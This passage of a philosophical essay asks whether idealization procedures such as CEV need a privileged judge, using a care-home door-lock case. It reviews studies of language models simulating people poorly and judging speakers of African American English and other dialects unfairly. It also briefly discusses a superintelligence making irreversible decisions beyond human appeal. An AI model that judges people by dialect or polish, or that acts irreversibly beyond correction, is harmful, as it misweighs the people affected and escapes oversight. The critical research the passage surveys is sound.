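Park and colleagues tested how much information such a model needs. They built simulations of each of their 1,052 participants, in a version of the study since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. They compared the simulations' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which is widely used in America, with the participants' real answers. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. Participants who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between these two figures each simulation closed.

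| What the simulation was built from | Answers matched | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 5% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics were barely more accurate than simulations given nothing about them. Their answers also varied only 70 per cent as much as real people's, compared with 87 per cent for simulations built from both interviews and surveys. However, using interviews alone widened the accuracy gap between racial groups by 1.8 percentage points compared with using age, sex, race and politics.

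Richer information did not help in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they behave when something is at stake. This matters for crediting tacit skill, because a simulation built from an interview with Huck Finn would contain his sincere belief that he ought to turn Jim in, and might do so even though Huck did not.

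A model told only which group a person belongs to may answer as an outsider to that group would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, some writing as members of a group and others as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 then answered as members of 16 groups. On questions about their lives and politics, the models' answers as non-binary people and people with impaired vision were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers. For example, when asked about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision began by saying they could not see the border.

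Wang and colleagues trace this to training text, which often mentions a group but rarely records whether the writer belongs to it. They also found that almost every simulated group was more uniform than the real one. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so its simulations tend to leave out the less common members of a group. Using names associated with a group instead of labels made simulated Black men and women somewhat more realistic, but raising the randomness of the output produced gibberish before the responses became as varied as those of real people.

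Newer models still have this problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions and compared the results with national surveys. The average gap was 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right 49 times. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of the time for two real people.

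Adding a life story to each profile did not help. This seems to contradict the interview results, but the stories came with ready-made profiles based on census data, so they could not contain what a particular person had told an interviewer. Whether life stories help is still unsettled, because *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that a different Korean simulation got worse without its life stories.

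Jang and colleagues also recreated a 2017 deliberation on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing them rose from 57 to 59 per cent. The researchers gave each simulated participant a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. With all six models, a majority of the simulated participants ended up against finishing the reactors. Results were similar when the simulated participants could not see each other's arguments, so a large part of the change did not come from discussion. This is a bad sign for CEV's clause about people who "had grown up farther together".

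Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to bring out arguments. The managers could ask twenty simulated residents what might be wrong with an alarm on the door, then ask real residents which of those objections they share.

### The AI as judge

An AI judge could read every contribution, apply the same instructions to each, and have no stake in the outcome. It might still treat the resident's words differently from the ethicist's.

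*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, many of them matched in meaning. Although the models were not told the speakers' race, they matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often chose conviction and the death penalty for them in hypothetical trials. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had widened the gap between these stated views and the models' associations with the dialect.

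In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet at once, and grew again when the researchers named the dialect. Retraining a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but not reliably when it compared them directly. An AI judge that ranks contributions against each other would routinely make direct comparisons of this kind.

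The bias depends on both the variety of English and the relationship being judged. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on sentences with the same meaning in four kinds of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the prestigious variety, did better than the American standard when the model was assessing a tenant, but did worse as the relationship became closer, from neighbour to roommate.

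Length can also sway an AI judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three of the models leaned towards the longer answer. They also usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short, but a preference for length alone would produce the same result. An ethicist who spends ten minutes on one point could therefore have an advantage over a resident who makes it in two sentences.

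AI judges partly reflect the people whose judgments developers use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgments, learned from 1.75 million of them, mostly supplied by educated crowd workers in the United States. When the people who label training data disagree, developers often keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) calls the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement *perspectival homogenization*. This can exclude the views of the people who know most about a question, and a judge trained on the remaining answers won't reflect their dissent.

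### The "view from everywhere"

W. Russell Neuman, a media scholar at New York University, is more hopeful about AI judgment. Rawls later proposed that people choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics answer that nobody can forget these things, and that trying to may discard what people have learned from them. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman 2026) suggests that a language model might reach impartiality in a different way, because it has no class or childhood but has learned from text about a vast range of lives. Its moral judgments might therefore amount to a "view from everywhere".

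The evidence so far is thin. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, 2025) found that models from eight companies gave broadly similar answers to five classic dilemmas, usually stressing fairness and the reduction of harm. This agreement does not show that the models reason impartially. Neuman points out that they could also agree because they average the opinions in their training text, repeat the norms of educated professionals, or were rewarded in later training for sounding inclusive. The new paper's abstract promises a comparison between human and model judgments, but the draft reports no results.

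He proposes to separate these explanations by using invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, who differ in wealth, health and population. If a model divides resources between them differently once they have familiar names, it is responding to the names.

The main objection is that written text over-represents those who write. Neuman accepts this, noting that literate, affluent people with institutional connections produce and preserve more documents, and that marginalised groups often appear in descriptions by outsiders. He adds that a minority view with a coherent intellectual tradition may shape a model more than a common intuition that few people have expressed well. This is the same bias towards articulate people, present before anyone asks the model a question. Wang and colleagues note that 37 per cent of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures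 pass on knowledge orally. Written records also omit things, as the night nurse's thirty years of log entries don't record how anyone was walking.

Neuman suggests that adding testimony from neglected groups would help with some of this, but he sees no neutral way to decide how much weight to give it. He would keep the model as an adviser and let the people it describes correct it. He calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" to ask a model what a community thinks instead of asking the community.

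### A wording-swap test

None of the dialect experiments measured how much weight a model gives a moral claim. A designer could measure this directly by presenting the same claim in different words.

1. **Collect real statements.** The managers take a hundred statements from former residents in their own words, including some that are mistaken or beside the point.
2. **Write other versions.** Each statement gets a polished version, a padded one and, where a speaker of the dialect can supply it, one in dialect. The original speaker confirms that they all mean the same. If the polished version of "I had to ask" includes a reason that he never gave, it fails.
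3. **Ask for weights.** The AI rates from 0 to 10 how strongly each version should count in the decision. It first rates them singly, then beside the ethicist's contribution.
4. **Add two comparisons.** It rates some versions twice, to show how much its scores vary anyway. It also rates a version that leaves out an important fact.

Suppose the AI gives polished statements an average score of 6.1 and plain ones 5.2, a gap of 0.9, while its repeated ratings of the same words differ by 0.2. Removing the fact that a man waited forty minutes for a key lowers the score by 1.5. Polish then affects the score 60 per cent as much as that fact does (0.9/1.5), so the managers should not let this AI weigh anything.

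They should report the gap separately for each kind of question. Nigerian Standard English gained in one setting and lost in others, and an average could have hidden both effects. They should also vary the language in which the AI explains itself. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. The language of a model's reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation in its judgments as the language of the dilemma, so a test that changed only the wording of the statements could miss the larger effect.

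### A simulation test

To test a simulator, the managers could interview 200 former residents, ask them thirty new questions, and repeat those questions two weeks later. They would build one set of simulated residents from demographic labels and another from the interviews, without giving either set the answers.

They would first check how often each simulation gives the same answers as the person it simulates. The floor is the score from always guessing the most common answer, and the ceiling is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. Next they would check whether the simulations disagree with each other as much as the residents do. If 24 of 40 residents favour locks but 39 of their 40 simulations do, the simulator has the right majority but leaves out nearly all the dissenters. They would also check whether the simulations reproduce differences within the group, such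 as whether people who had their own keys were more content. For open questions, they could borrow Wang and colleagues' method and have staff write what they think a resident would say. A simulation has failed if its answers are closer to the staff's than to the residents', even if they sound plausible.

At least one item should be a real choice, such as whether to take a free room on an unlocked corridor for a week. The economic games showed that a simulator can get better at predicting people's opinions without getting better at predicting what they do.

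A model could pass both tests and still be unfit for use in an idealization procedure. The wording-swap test only checks whether an AI treats two versions of a claim alike, so an AI that rated every report of humiliation 1 out of 10 would pass. The test also needs a claim to reword, so it can't cover what the nurse notices but never says. The simulation test treats people's present answers as correct. If a resident wrongly blames himself for the lock, an accurate simulation of him will too. An idealization procedure depends most on what he would think after decades of further experience, and no one can check a simulation of that.

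The comparison would also leave out some people. A man with severe dementia can't answer thirty questions, so the managers couldn't test a simulation of him, even though they would have more reason to simulate him than any other resident.

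## Whether a procedure can do without a privileged judge

The wording-swap test shows whether an AI gives plain and polished statements the same weight, but the managers had to decide beforehand that it should. They have made similar decisions throughout, including which nights to ask the nurse about, whom to count as a former resident, and what would count against a simulator. A sceptic could say that the managers have replaced the ethicist as the privileged judge.

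### The regress

The sceptic's argument has six steps.

1. A procedure that credits some contributions as knowledge, and not others, needs a standard for telling them apart.
2. Either somebody laid down that standard, or a further procedure produced it.
3. The further procedure had to prefer some proposed standards to others, so it needed a standard too.
4. Somebody laid down that standard, or yet another procedure produced it, and so on.
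5. The managers can't run infinitely many procedures before winter, so the series stops at a standard that somebody laid down.
6. That person therefore decides which knowledge counts, and nobody in the procedure can challenge the decision.

A much older kind of idealization has a similar problem. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a well-informed bystander with nothing at stake would see it. For Smith, approving of someone's feelings means imagining oneself in her place and finding that one would feel the same. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* bases a standard of right and wrong on this bystander, then takes up Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's dilemma about how anyone could check the standard. If the bystander reviews his own reactions, he will automatically approve of them, because he is comparing them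 with themselves. If another bystander reviews them, someone has to explain why one bystander sets the standard for conduct and a different one sets the standard for bystanders.

Ben-Moshe thinks this dilemma may affect every theory that defines right and wrong by an ideal observer's reactions. To escape it, a theory needs a standard for reviewing standards and a good reason for using that standard. Ben-Moshe proposes a standard of accessibility, under which actual people ask whether they could recognise the best version of themselves in the idealized observer. The reason is that if people could not recognise themselves in the observer, it would have no clear authority over them and might not move them to act.

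This would let the nurse reject an idealized nurse who decides everything from a manual. But much depends on how "could" is read. Ben-Moshe holds that most slaveholders could have reached an impartial view by reasoning from their own wish to deserve approval, even if they chose not to, so their refusal does not count against the standard. That seems right about slaveholders, but an ethicist could likewise insist that the nurse would recognise the manual-following nurse as her best self if she thought about it properly.

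### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith doubts that idealization can settle what a person values, although his cases of Denny and Ernesto make it look natural. He criticizes the view that a person's idealized attitudes make things valuable for her. On that view, there is no independent truth for the procedure to aim at. Somebody still has to specify the procedure, and he finds problems wherever the specification comes from.

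The facts alone don't fully settle what someone's idealized self would value. If her values conflict, more information won't determine which should give way, and the order in which she learns things may change what she ends up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If an altruist discovers that it would convert her too, it's unclear whether her idealized self should read it.

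A person's present preferences about how to idealize may also conflict. If they do not, they become infallible, because the procedure uses them to judge all her other attitudes without ever judging them.

Judging an idealization procedure by **the preferences a person would have once idealized** is circular, because those preferences depend on the procedure. Too many procedures can also pass this test. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible might look back on the brainwashing as the moment she understood what matters.

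Adding more checks doesn't produce a natural stopping point. Ten copies of a person could each think about a step of her reasoning for a thousand years before approving it, but Carlsmith asks why a hundred copies shouldn't then check the ten. He allows that the answers might converge, or that people might tolerate some vagueness, since nearly all his possible idealized selves would agree that he should not devote his life to eating bricks. In the end, he treats idealized selves as advisers whom the actual person can follow or ignore. This is attractive for one person's values, but when three people are deciding about a door, they also need to know whose choice it is.

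Independent moral facts would give the procedure a target, but the ethicist and the nurse would still disagree about which standard to use to find them.

### Naming the judge and holding her to account

The managers could accept the sceptic's argument and try to make the judge safe. They could appoint a panel of three, publish the rule it applies, and require it to explain in writing why it sets aside any contribution. Members would serve for a year, and residents and relatives could remove them sooner. People accept courts on roughly these terms. The main advantage is that everyone knows whom to blame, whereas a resident who loses influence because of the weights in a formula may never find out who chose them.

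Yudkowsky considers a judge with a much narrower job, a Last Judge who would look at the outcome the AI had extrapolated and answer only yes or no. She would be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, and could stop a disaster but not rewrite the future to her own taste. Yudkowsky is unsure whether CEV needs a Last Judge, partly because someone from the past would then hold a veto over the future. Much about America in 2000 would have horrified people from 1800, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge might be similarly horrified by a good outcome and reject it.

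Accountability also takes time. If the panel ignores the nurse, relatives can replace it in the spring and the new panel can reopen the question of the doors. Removing a Last Judge would be useless once a superintelligence had brought about the outcome she approved. Whoever reviews the panel also needs some idea of good judging. If only people who can rebut a written ruling complain, the panel will answer mainly to people like the ethicist. So naming the judge doesn't end the regress, but a panel that residents can actually overrule and remove is not a privileged judge.

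### Letting the procedure judge itself

The CEV clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves the choice of standard to the people the AI is modelling. Because the method can be rewritten in later rounds, the starting version only has to be good enough to work out what those people think should replace it.

Yudkowsky's best argument for doing without a privileged judge starts from the advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers, whose values he rejects, if they were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would not want them to build in their present opinions, so he doesn't build in his own. This is a good reason to leave room for correction, but a much weaker reason to trust whatever standard the process settles on, because a standard can meet its own criteria and still be wrong.

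Suppose the managers are choosing between two standards. *Reasons* credits people according to how well they answer objections, and *Record* credits them according to how often they have been right on similar nights. The ethicist proposes Reasons and can answer nine out of ten objections to it, while the nurse proposes Record and can answer only two out of ten. On the twenty nights from the log, the nurse judged 17 correctly and the ethicist 11. The managers apply each standard to the choice between the two.

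| Standard the managers apply | Credit for the ethicist, who proposes Reasons | Credit for the nurse, who proposes Record | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 0.90 | 0.20 | Reasons |
| Record | 0.55 | 0.85 | Record |

Each standard comes out as correct when it is used to judge itself. Neither the nurse's being right about restless men nor the ethicist's skill at answering objections obviously makes either of them right about standards.

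Starting from a compromise only hides the choice, because whoever sets the starting weights still decides the result. If the managers give Reasons a share *w* of the weight and Record the rest, the ethicist's proposal scores 0.9w + 0.55(1 − w) and the nurse's scores 0.2w + 0.85(1 − w). The two are equal when *w* is 0.3. The mixture is replaced by Reasons if *w* is higher than that and by Record if it is lower.

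Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and he is content with that as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. He also says that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But the choice of endpoint determines whether anyone listens to the nurse.

The programmers also have to decide whose wishes the first round includes. Yudkowsky would not start by giving each person their own wish, because such a system could never revise its rules for how people's wishes interact. He adds that if the AI extrapolated people with Alzheimer's disease separately, they might lack the complexity to want what others would call rescue. He would leave such questions to the extrapolated majority. Other people's idealized wishes could then decide how much it matters that a resident with dementia wants to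 go outside tonight.

Still, the managers should run the self-endorsement test, because some standards fail it. Suppose their standard was to credit whatever most residents believed. If most residents believed that the nurse knew better than they did, the managers would have to replace the standard in order to follow it.

### Letting participants recognise one another

PageRank and respect weights spread the judging so widely that no single verdict has to settle the outcome. But both fail when others can't recognise what someone knows, and the members of a group can also end up recognising only each other.

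Suppose ten staff and forty former residents rate how strongly the humiliation of asking for a key should count against a lock, and each group gives weight only to its own members' judgments. After repeated averaging, the staff settle on 20 and the former residents on 80, and further rounds won't bring them closer. The managers get 68 if they average over people and 50 if they average over groups. They can't determine which average to use from how much weight the participants give one another's judgments.

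One nurse would be enough to bring everyone to a single figure, provided both groups trusted her and she gave some weight to both. If the groups trusted her equally, how she divided her own trust between them would determine how much each group counted toward it. She would then have much of a judge's power without anyone having appointed her.

### Asking what every qualified person could accept

In his later work, Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when people can justify it on grounds acceptable to all reasonable citizens, whether or not those grounds are true. A designer could require the same of the standard for crediting knowledge. Every qualified person would then have a veto over the standard, which should protect people a majority would ignore.

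It would also block some obvious candidates for privileged judge. Lister (2010) explains in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that the philosopher David Estlund uses a requirement of this kind against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education improves government, other things being equal. But a citizen could reasonably suspect that educated people share biases that cancel out the benefit. The resident could make the same objection to giving the ethicist extra weight.

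It is hard to say who is qualified. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, points out that the requirement is itself one of the grounds for political decisions, so it has to pass its own test. If it gave a veto only to redheads, many redheads would reject it as absurd, and their rejection would rule it out. To pass, it must pick out an *insular* group, whose members each grant a veto to everyone in the group and to nobody else. Many different groups could be insular, and Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious group. If they all thought that only Branch Davidians should have a veto, they would pass the test as well as reasonable citizens do.

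Estlund concludes that defenders of the requirement must claim that their account of who is qualified is true, not just acceptable to the people it picks out. Other principles need only be acceptable. Siscoe and Schaefer argue, against Estlund and others, that a theory like Rawls's can avoid taking a position on truth. Even if they are right, the managers would still have to use some account of who is qualified.

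Estlund also notes that nobody is reasonable all the time, so people hold the veto only when they are being reasonable. This prevents a crank from blocking everything forever, but somebody then has to decide whether the resident was being reasonable when he flatly refused.

Lister doubts that any plausible group is insular. To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose that views about the doors run from 0 (never lock) to 100 (always lock), and that everyone considers views within 30 points of her own reasonable. If the managers treat views from 30 to 70 as qualified, the people at 30 will reject the people at 70. If they narrow the range to between 45 and 55, the members will all accept one another, but they will also accept outsiders, such as someone at 60. For the group to be insular, a person at its edge would have to accept someone at the far end while rejecting an outsider one point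 away.

In later work, Estlund replies that accepting the right standard can be part of what makes someone qualified. Lister answers that the standard would then pass its own test by definition. In the care home, a resident who complained that the managers' idea of a reasonable person left out people like him would count as unreasonable for complaining. Bright feared that educated elites would dismiss a group's members in the same way.

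Another version of the requirement suits inarticulate people better. On what Lister calls a *convergence* view, everyone must be able to accept the decision, but their reasons can differ. For example, the resident might accept the three-month trial of unlocked doors because nobody has to ask for a key, the ethicist because the managers can reverse it, and the nurse because it seems right to her. None of them has to persuade the others of their reasons.

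The managers would still need to say whose refusal counts and what happens if someone refuses. Lister warns that people can reasonably disagree about which option amounts to doing nothing. Leaving the doors unlocked looks like doing nothing, but a daughter might say the home has done something to her father if it lets him walk into traffic.

### Keeping the standard provisional

The managers could plan to find out where a standard fails instead of trying to justify it before using it. Elizabeth Anderson (2023), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asks in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* how people can tell moral progress from mere change without assuming the answer they prefer. She looks at how the change came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something, they have reason to think the change was progress. They can learn by reducing their biases, and by *experiments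 in living*, in which they try an arrangement and see whether everyone concerned can live with it.

Anderson's main case is slavery. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, she discusses Nicolas de Condorcet, the French philosopher behind the jury theorem. Condorcet acknowledged that slavery grievously violated people's rights. But he worried about the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, and his plan would have kept most people born into slavery at that time enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson infers that he was biased, since he was willing to prolong one violation of rights and not the other.

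Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were better off than wage workers in the North. Enslaved people refuted them by continually escaping north, while no comparable number of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Others broke tools or walked off the plantation without a pass. Anderson treats each act of resistance as a declaration that the person did not accept the regime, and so as evidence about whether people could agree to live under it.

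Anderson uses the word *contention* for complaint and disruption of this kind. In her view, powerful people need to experience it because they can ignore criticism that has no consequences for them. She compares techniques that counteract the bias of the powerful to blind trials in medicine. They make conclusions more reliable but don't guarantee that they are true. Excluded people can also go on correcting a standard after a reform. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery, and Anderson argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that freed people helped shape how their societies understood freedom by contesting its terms.

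Contention is especially useful here because it doesn't depend on eloquence. A resident with dementia who tries the door handle every night may be rejecting the lock as clearly as he can. He may also be looking for the toilet, so someone should walk with him and find out.

The history of slavery supports a weaker conclusion than Anderson's general account of progress. People now agree about slavery, and they can easily describe a change they approve of as learning. Slaveholders also resisted, eventually with an army, so a designer needs a way to tell one kind of resistance from the other. Anderson can do this because she holds that right principles are ones everyone could accept together, and slavery clearly fails that test. But somebody has to defend that standard. Protest by the people affected can't be the only source of correction, because animals and people not yet born cannot protest.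 Countries nevertheless have animal welfare laws, which people's moral reasoning must have helped to bring about.

For the care home, a provisional standard might work as follows.

- The managers adopt a rule for crediting contributions, to run for three months.
- They keep a record of everything the rule leads them to set aside, including what the nurse said about the coat and the wall.
- Anyone the decision affects can appeal, or somebody can appeal for him. A plain "no", or a hand on the door every night, is enough to start an appeal.
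- People who did not write the rule hear the appeal, and at least one of them has lived in a locked home.
- The managers say in advance what would count as failure. One sign would be that the evidence they set aside predicts how residents will settle better than the evidence they credited.
- A failure or a successful appeal leads to a revision. People can appeal against the rules for appeals as well.

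The managers still need standards for recognising a failure. But they can ask different people to choose the standards for injuries, appeals and predictions, so that no one person controls every test. If the nurse's discarded remarks turn out to predict who settles, even the person who wrote the rule excluding them has a reason to change it.

CEV would change its rules in response to protest it predicts. "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now," Yudkowsky writes. This could prevent harm that an appeal would discover only afterwards. But the AI would rely on its own model of who would scream, and that model could be wrong. Slaveholders believed the people they enslaved were content, and the escapes were such strong evidence because they contradicted that belief. Anderson similarly distrusts imagined deliberation because people often regret even carefully weighed decisions. A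 designer who uses forecasts of protest should therefore leave people able to actually protest.

### Does the uncorrected procedure have a judge too?

The sceptic's argument also applies to an idealization procedure that makes no allowance for lived experience or tacit skill. Whoever chose reflection and consistency as its conditions credited the ethicist's kind of knowledge over the nurse's, perhaps without noticing. A critic therefore can't reject the corrections simply because someone has to judge which knowledge they should credit.

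A defender of the uncorrected version can answer that its conditions are less open to dispute. Hardly anyone would want the managers to base their decision on false beliefs about how often residents fall. People who favour locks and people who oppose them can both agree to correct those beliefs before they know which side the correction will help. By contrast, if the managers reserve 40 per cent of the influence for a man who hated his locked home, everyone can see in advance that this will move the decision against locks.

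This is convincing about true beliefs but less so about the other conditions. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate a person's other values rather than be one value among many, and why her calm judgments should outrank her heated ones. But few people on either side would object to corrections such as hearing from someone who has lived behind a locked door, or letting him check what the managers wrote down.

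So the designer has to defend each condition separately, whether or not it belongs to the original procedure, and ask who had the chance to contest it. In Huck Finn's town, a rule that ignored Jim's testimony would have looked uncontroversial to almost everyone who had a say.

### A judge nobody can challenge

The sceptic's argument treats having a standard, having a judge and having a privileged judge as if they came together.

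| What the procedure has | Example in the care home | Can a designer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | Credit people who have been right on similar nights. | No. Crediting everyone equally is also a standard. |
| A judge | A panel decides which nights were similar. | Not in practice, because somebody has to apply the standard to particular cases. |
| A privileged judge | Nobody can appeal against the panel's rulings. | Often, if people can challenge a ruling in time to change the outcome. |

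The argument proves that a standard is needed and makes a good case that there will be a judge. A standard may grow out of custom without anyone setting it, but somebody still has to apply it when a man is standing at the door in his coat. The claim in step 6 that nobody can challenge this person does not follow from the earlier steps. The series stops because the managers have run out of time, and somebody can reopen it next month.

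If a majority can abolish the right to challenge, it can vote to create a privileged judge, but if nobody can abolish it, whoever wrote that rule has put something beyond dispute. The managers could make abolition possible but slow by requiring two votes held a year apart and continuing to hear appeals in between. Or they could follow Estlund's example and openly defend this one rule as true. Even a permanent rule need not create a privileged judge, provided that no single person or body has final authority to interpret it.

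In some cases, the designer cannot avoid a privileged judge. People can challenge an irreversible decision only before it takes effect, so whoever approves an AI that will permanently reshape the world makes a decision that no later appeal can reverse. A right of appeal also does nothing for a resident who cannot use it and has no one to use it for him. If one member of staff works the corridor alone and decides each night whether his hand on the door means anything, she is a privileged judge for him, even if the managers' rules allow appeals. A second person on the corridor, or a relative who sometimes stays the night, would do more to change that than another rule.
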